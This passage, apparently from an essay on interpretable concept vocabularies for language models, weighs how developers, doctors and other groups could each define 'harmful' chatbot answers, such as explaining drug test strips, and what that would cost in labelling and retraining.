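Three separate variables would show where the groups disagree, but someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should do. If any group could veto a response, the chatbot could neither explain the test strips nor refuse. A majority vote would block the bomb instructions and allow the test strip explanation. But if the police joined as a fourth group and agreed with the developers, the vote on the test strips would be tied. The result depends on which groups get a vocabulary, and developers could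 also cite whichever vocabulary made their model look best.

More vocabularies also require more work. If five people from each group each labelled 10,000 answers, one vocabulary would take 50,000 judgments and three would take 150,000. Developers would have to test every variable for leakage. They would also have to check whether variables overlap, because suppressing one might have little effect if another carried the same information.

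A design that needs less training would enforce one set of more specific variables, such as "gives instructions", "involves an illegal drug", "reduces the risk of overdose" and "refuses". Each group could then define "harmful" as its own combination of these. The groups could change their definitions without retraining the model, and a critic could see exactly where two definitions differed. Madsen and colleagues hope that individuals will be able to define, audit and extend the vocabularies that models use to explain themselves, and this design would go some way towards that.

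But the groups would still depend on the underlying list of variables. If the list left out "reduces the risk of overdose", the doctors might be unable to express their definition with the remaining variables. They could train a probe to look for the missing concept, but finding it would not show that the model used it. To make the model's answers depend on the concept through a readable variable, the developers would have to label new examples and retrain the model, and the doctors would need some way to make them do it.
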